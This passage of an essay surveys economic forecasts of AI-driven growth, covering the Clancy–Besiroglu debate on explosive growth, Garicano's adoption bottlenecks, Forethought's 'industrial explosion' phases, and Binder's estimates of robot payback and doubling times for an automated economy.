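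*The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch, addresses how long the bottlenecks would last. They discuss whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would cause "explosive" growth, meaning at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

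Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, a robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice, and builders need planning permission. He thinks no single bottleneck would hold back the whole economy, but different ones would hold back different industries. Like Cowen, he expects the industries without bottlenecks to become a small part of the economy.

Besiroglu replies that companies would pay to remove whatever was holding them back. A rocket company could launch dozens of designs at nearly the same time, instead of launching one, studying the explosion and launching another a year later. He also thinks output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if AI could never do more than three quarters of all tasks. The formula supports tenfold better than a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI on those three quarters raises output fourfold,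 or sixteenfold if all the displaced workers move to the remaining quarter.

They are forecasting growth, though, so Clancy could be right even if offices adopted AI very quickly.

Garicano's objection to explosive growth is more about adoption itself. He told Epoch AI that AI could suggest any number of new proteins, but none would become a medicine until the FDA approved it and doctors learned to use it. He thinks people in Silicon Valley expect too much because they mostly see AI used for coding, where it works best. He also expects professions to defend themselves, for instance by making it illegal to sell a house without a lawyer's signature.

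Yet Garicano expects a sudden jump once AI no longer needs supervision. As long as a lawyer has to catch its mistakes, her time limits how much work gets done. When it can work alone, that limit disappears, and a profession that seemed hardly affected could change very quickly. A superintelligence could presumably do most office work unsupervised, so the delays he describes would apply mainly where the law requires somebody's approval.

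### Robots and factories

Physical work needs equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. Researchers at Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without human labour, and finally factories build things with atomic precision.

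Physical work could start to use AI long before robots were common. A superintelligence could look at a broken boiler through a phone's camera and tell an untrained person which valve to turn. This first phase would need few new machines, but people would still have to do the manual work.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week, and how far natural resources would limit it. Such rapid growth is much more speculative, since nobody has built a factory that can make ordinary goods atom by atom. Some readers of *The industrial explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025) think even Forethought's figures are too cautious. One objects that the paper treats the speed at which living things multiply as an upper limit, although evolution did not select for the fastest possible rate. Another, David Manheim, thinks the paper underestimates what AI-directed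 workers could do, because the best workers may be many times better than the average.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more conservative calculation that assumes no new technology beyond AGI. He uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, extra factories are of little use without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. An economy that could build its own workers could put nearly everything into expansion, and Binder finds that it would double its physical output about once a year. Even with construction delays, it would double in well under two years. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

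Employers would have a strong incentive to buy robots. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This estimate leaves out repairs, the AI that controls the robot and the cost of rearranging the workplace. But even if these tripled the total cost, the robot would pay for itself in about four months.

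A yearly doubling describes an already automated economy, and reaching that point would take longer. Binder estimates that overall production would need several years to double after AGI arrived. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and builders, so physical goods would become more expensive at first and factories might hire more people. If the world had 10 million robots and the number doubled every year, it would take nearly seven years to reach a billion.

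Binder answers the weak-link argument by arguing that displaced workers could do the tasks robots couldn't. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. This assumes that the displaced workers could learn those tasks and would be willing to do them. Binder also doesn't expect minerals to run short, since mining is only about 1 percent of output. But cheap oil would run out, and giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

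He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That makes sense for a forecast of when the industrial explosion begins, but a few years is a long time for a welder or a government that has to adjust. The estimate of a few years is also partly an assumption, because his tables show how much steel and electricity a factory needs but not how long its owner takes to decide to build it.

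Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because factories would move to whichever state or country allowed robots. Such moves would put little pressure on governments to allow robots in care homes, because residents need to be washed and dressed where they live.
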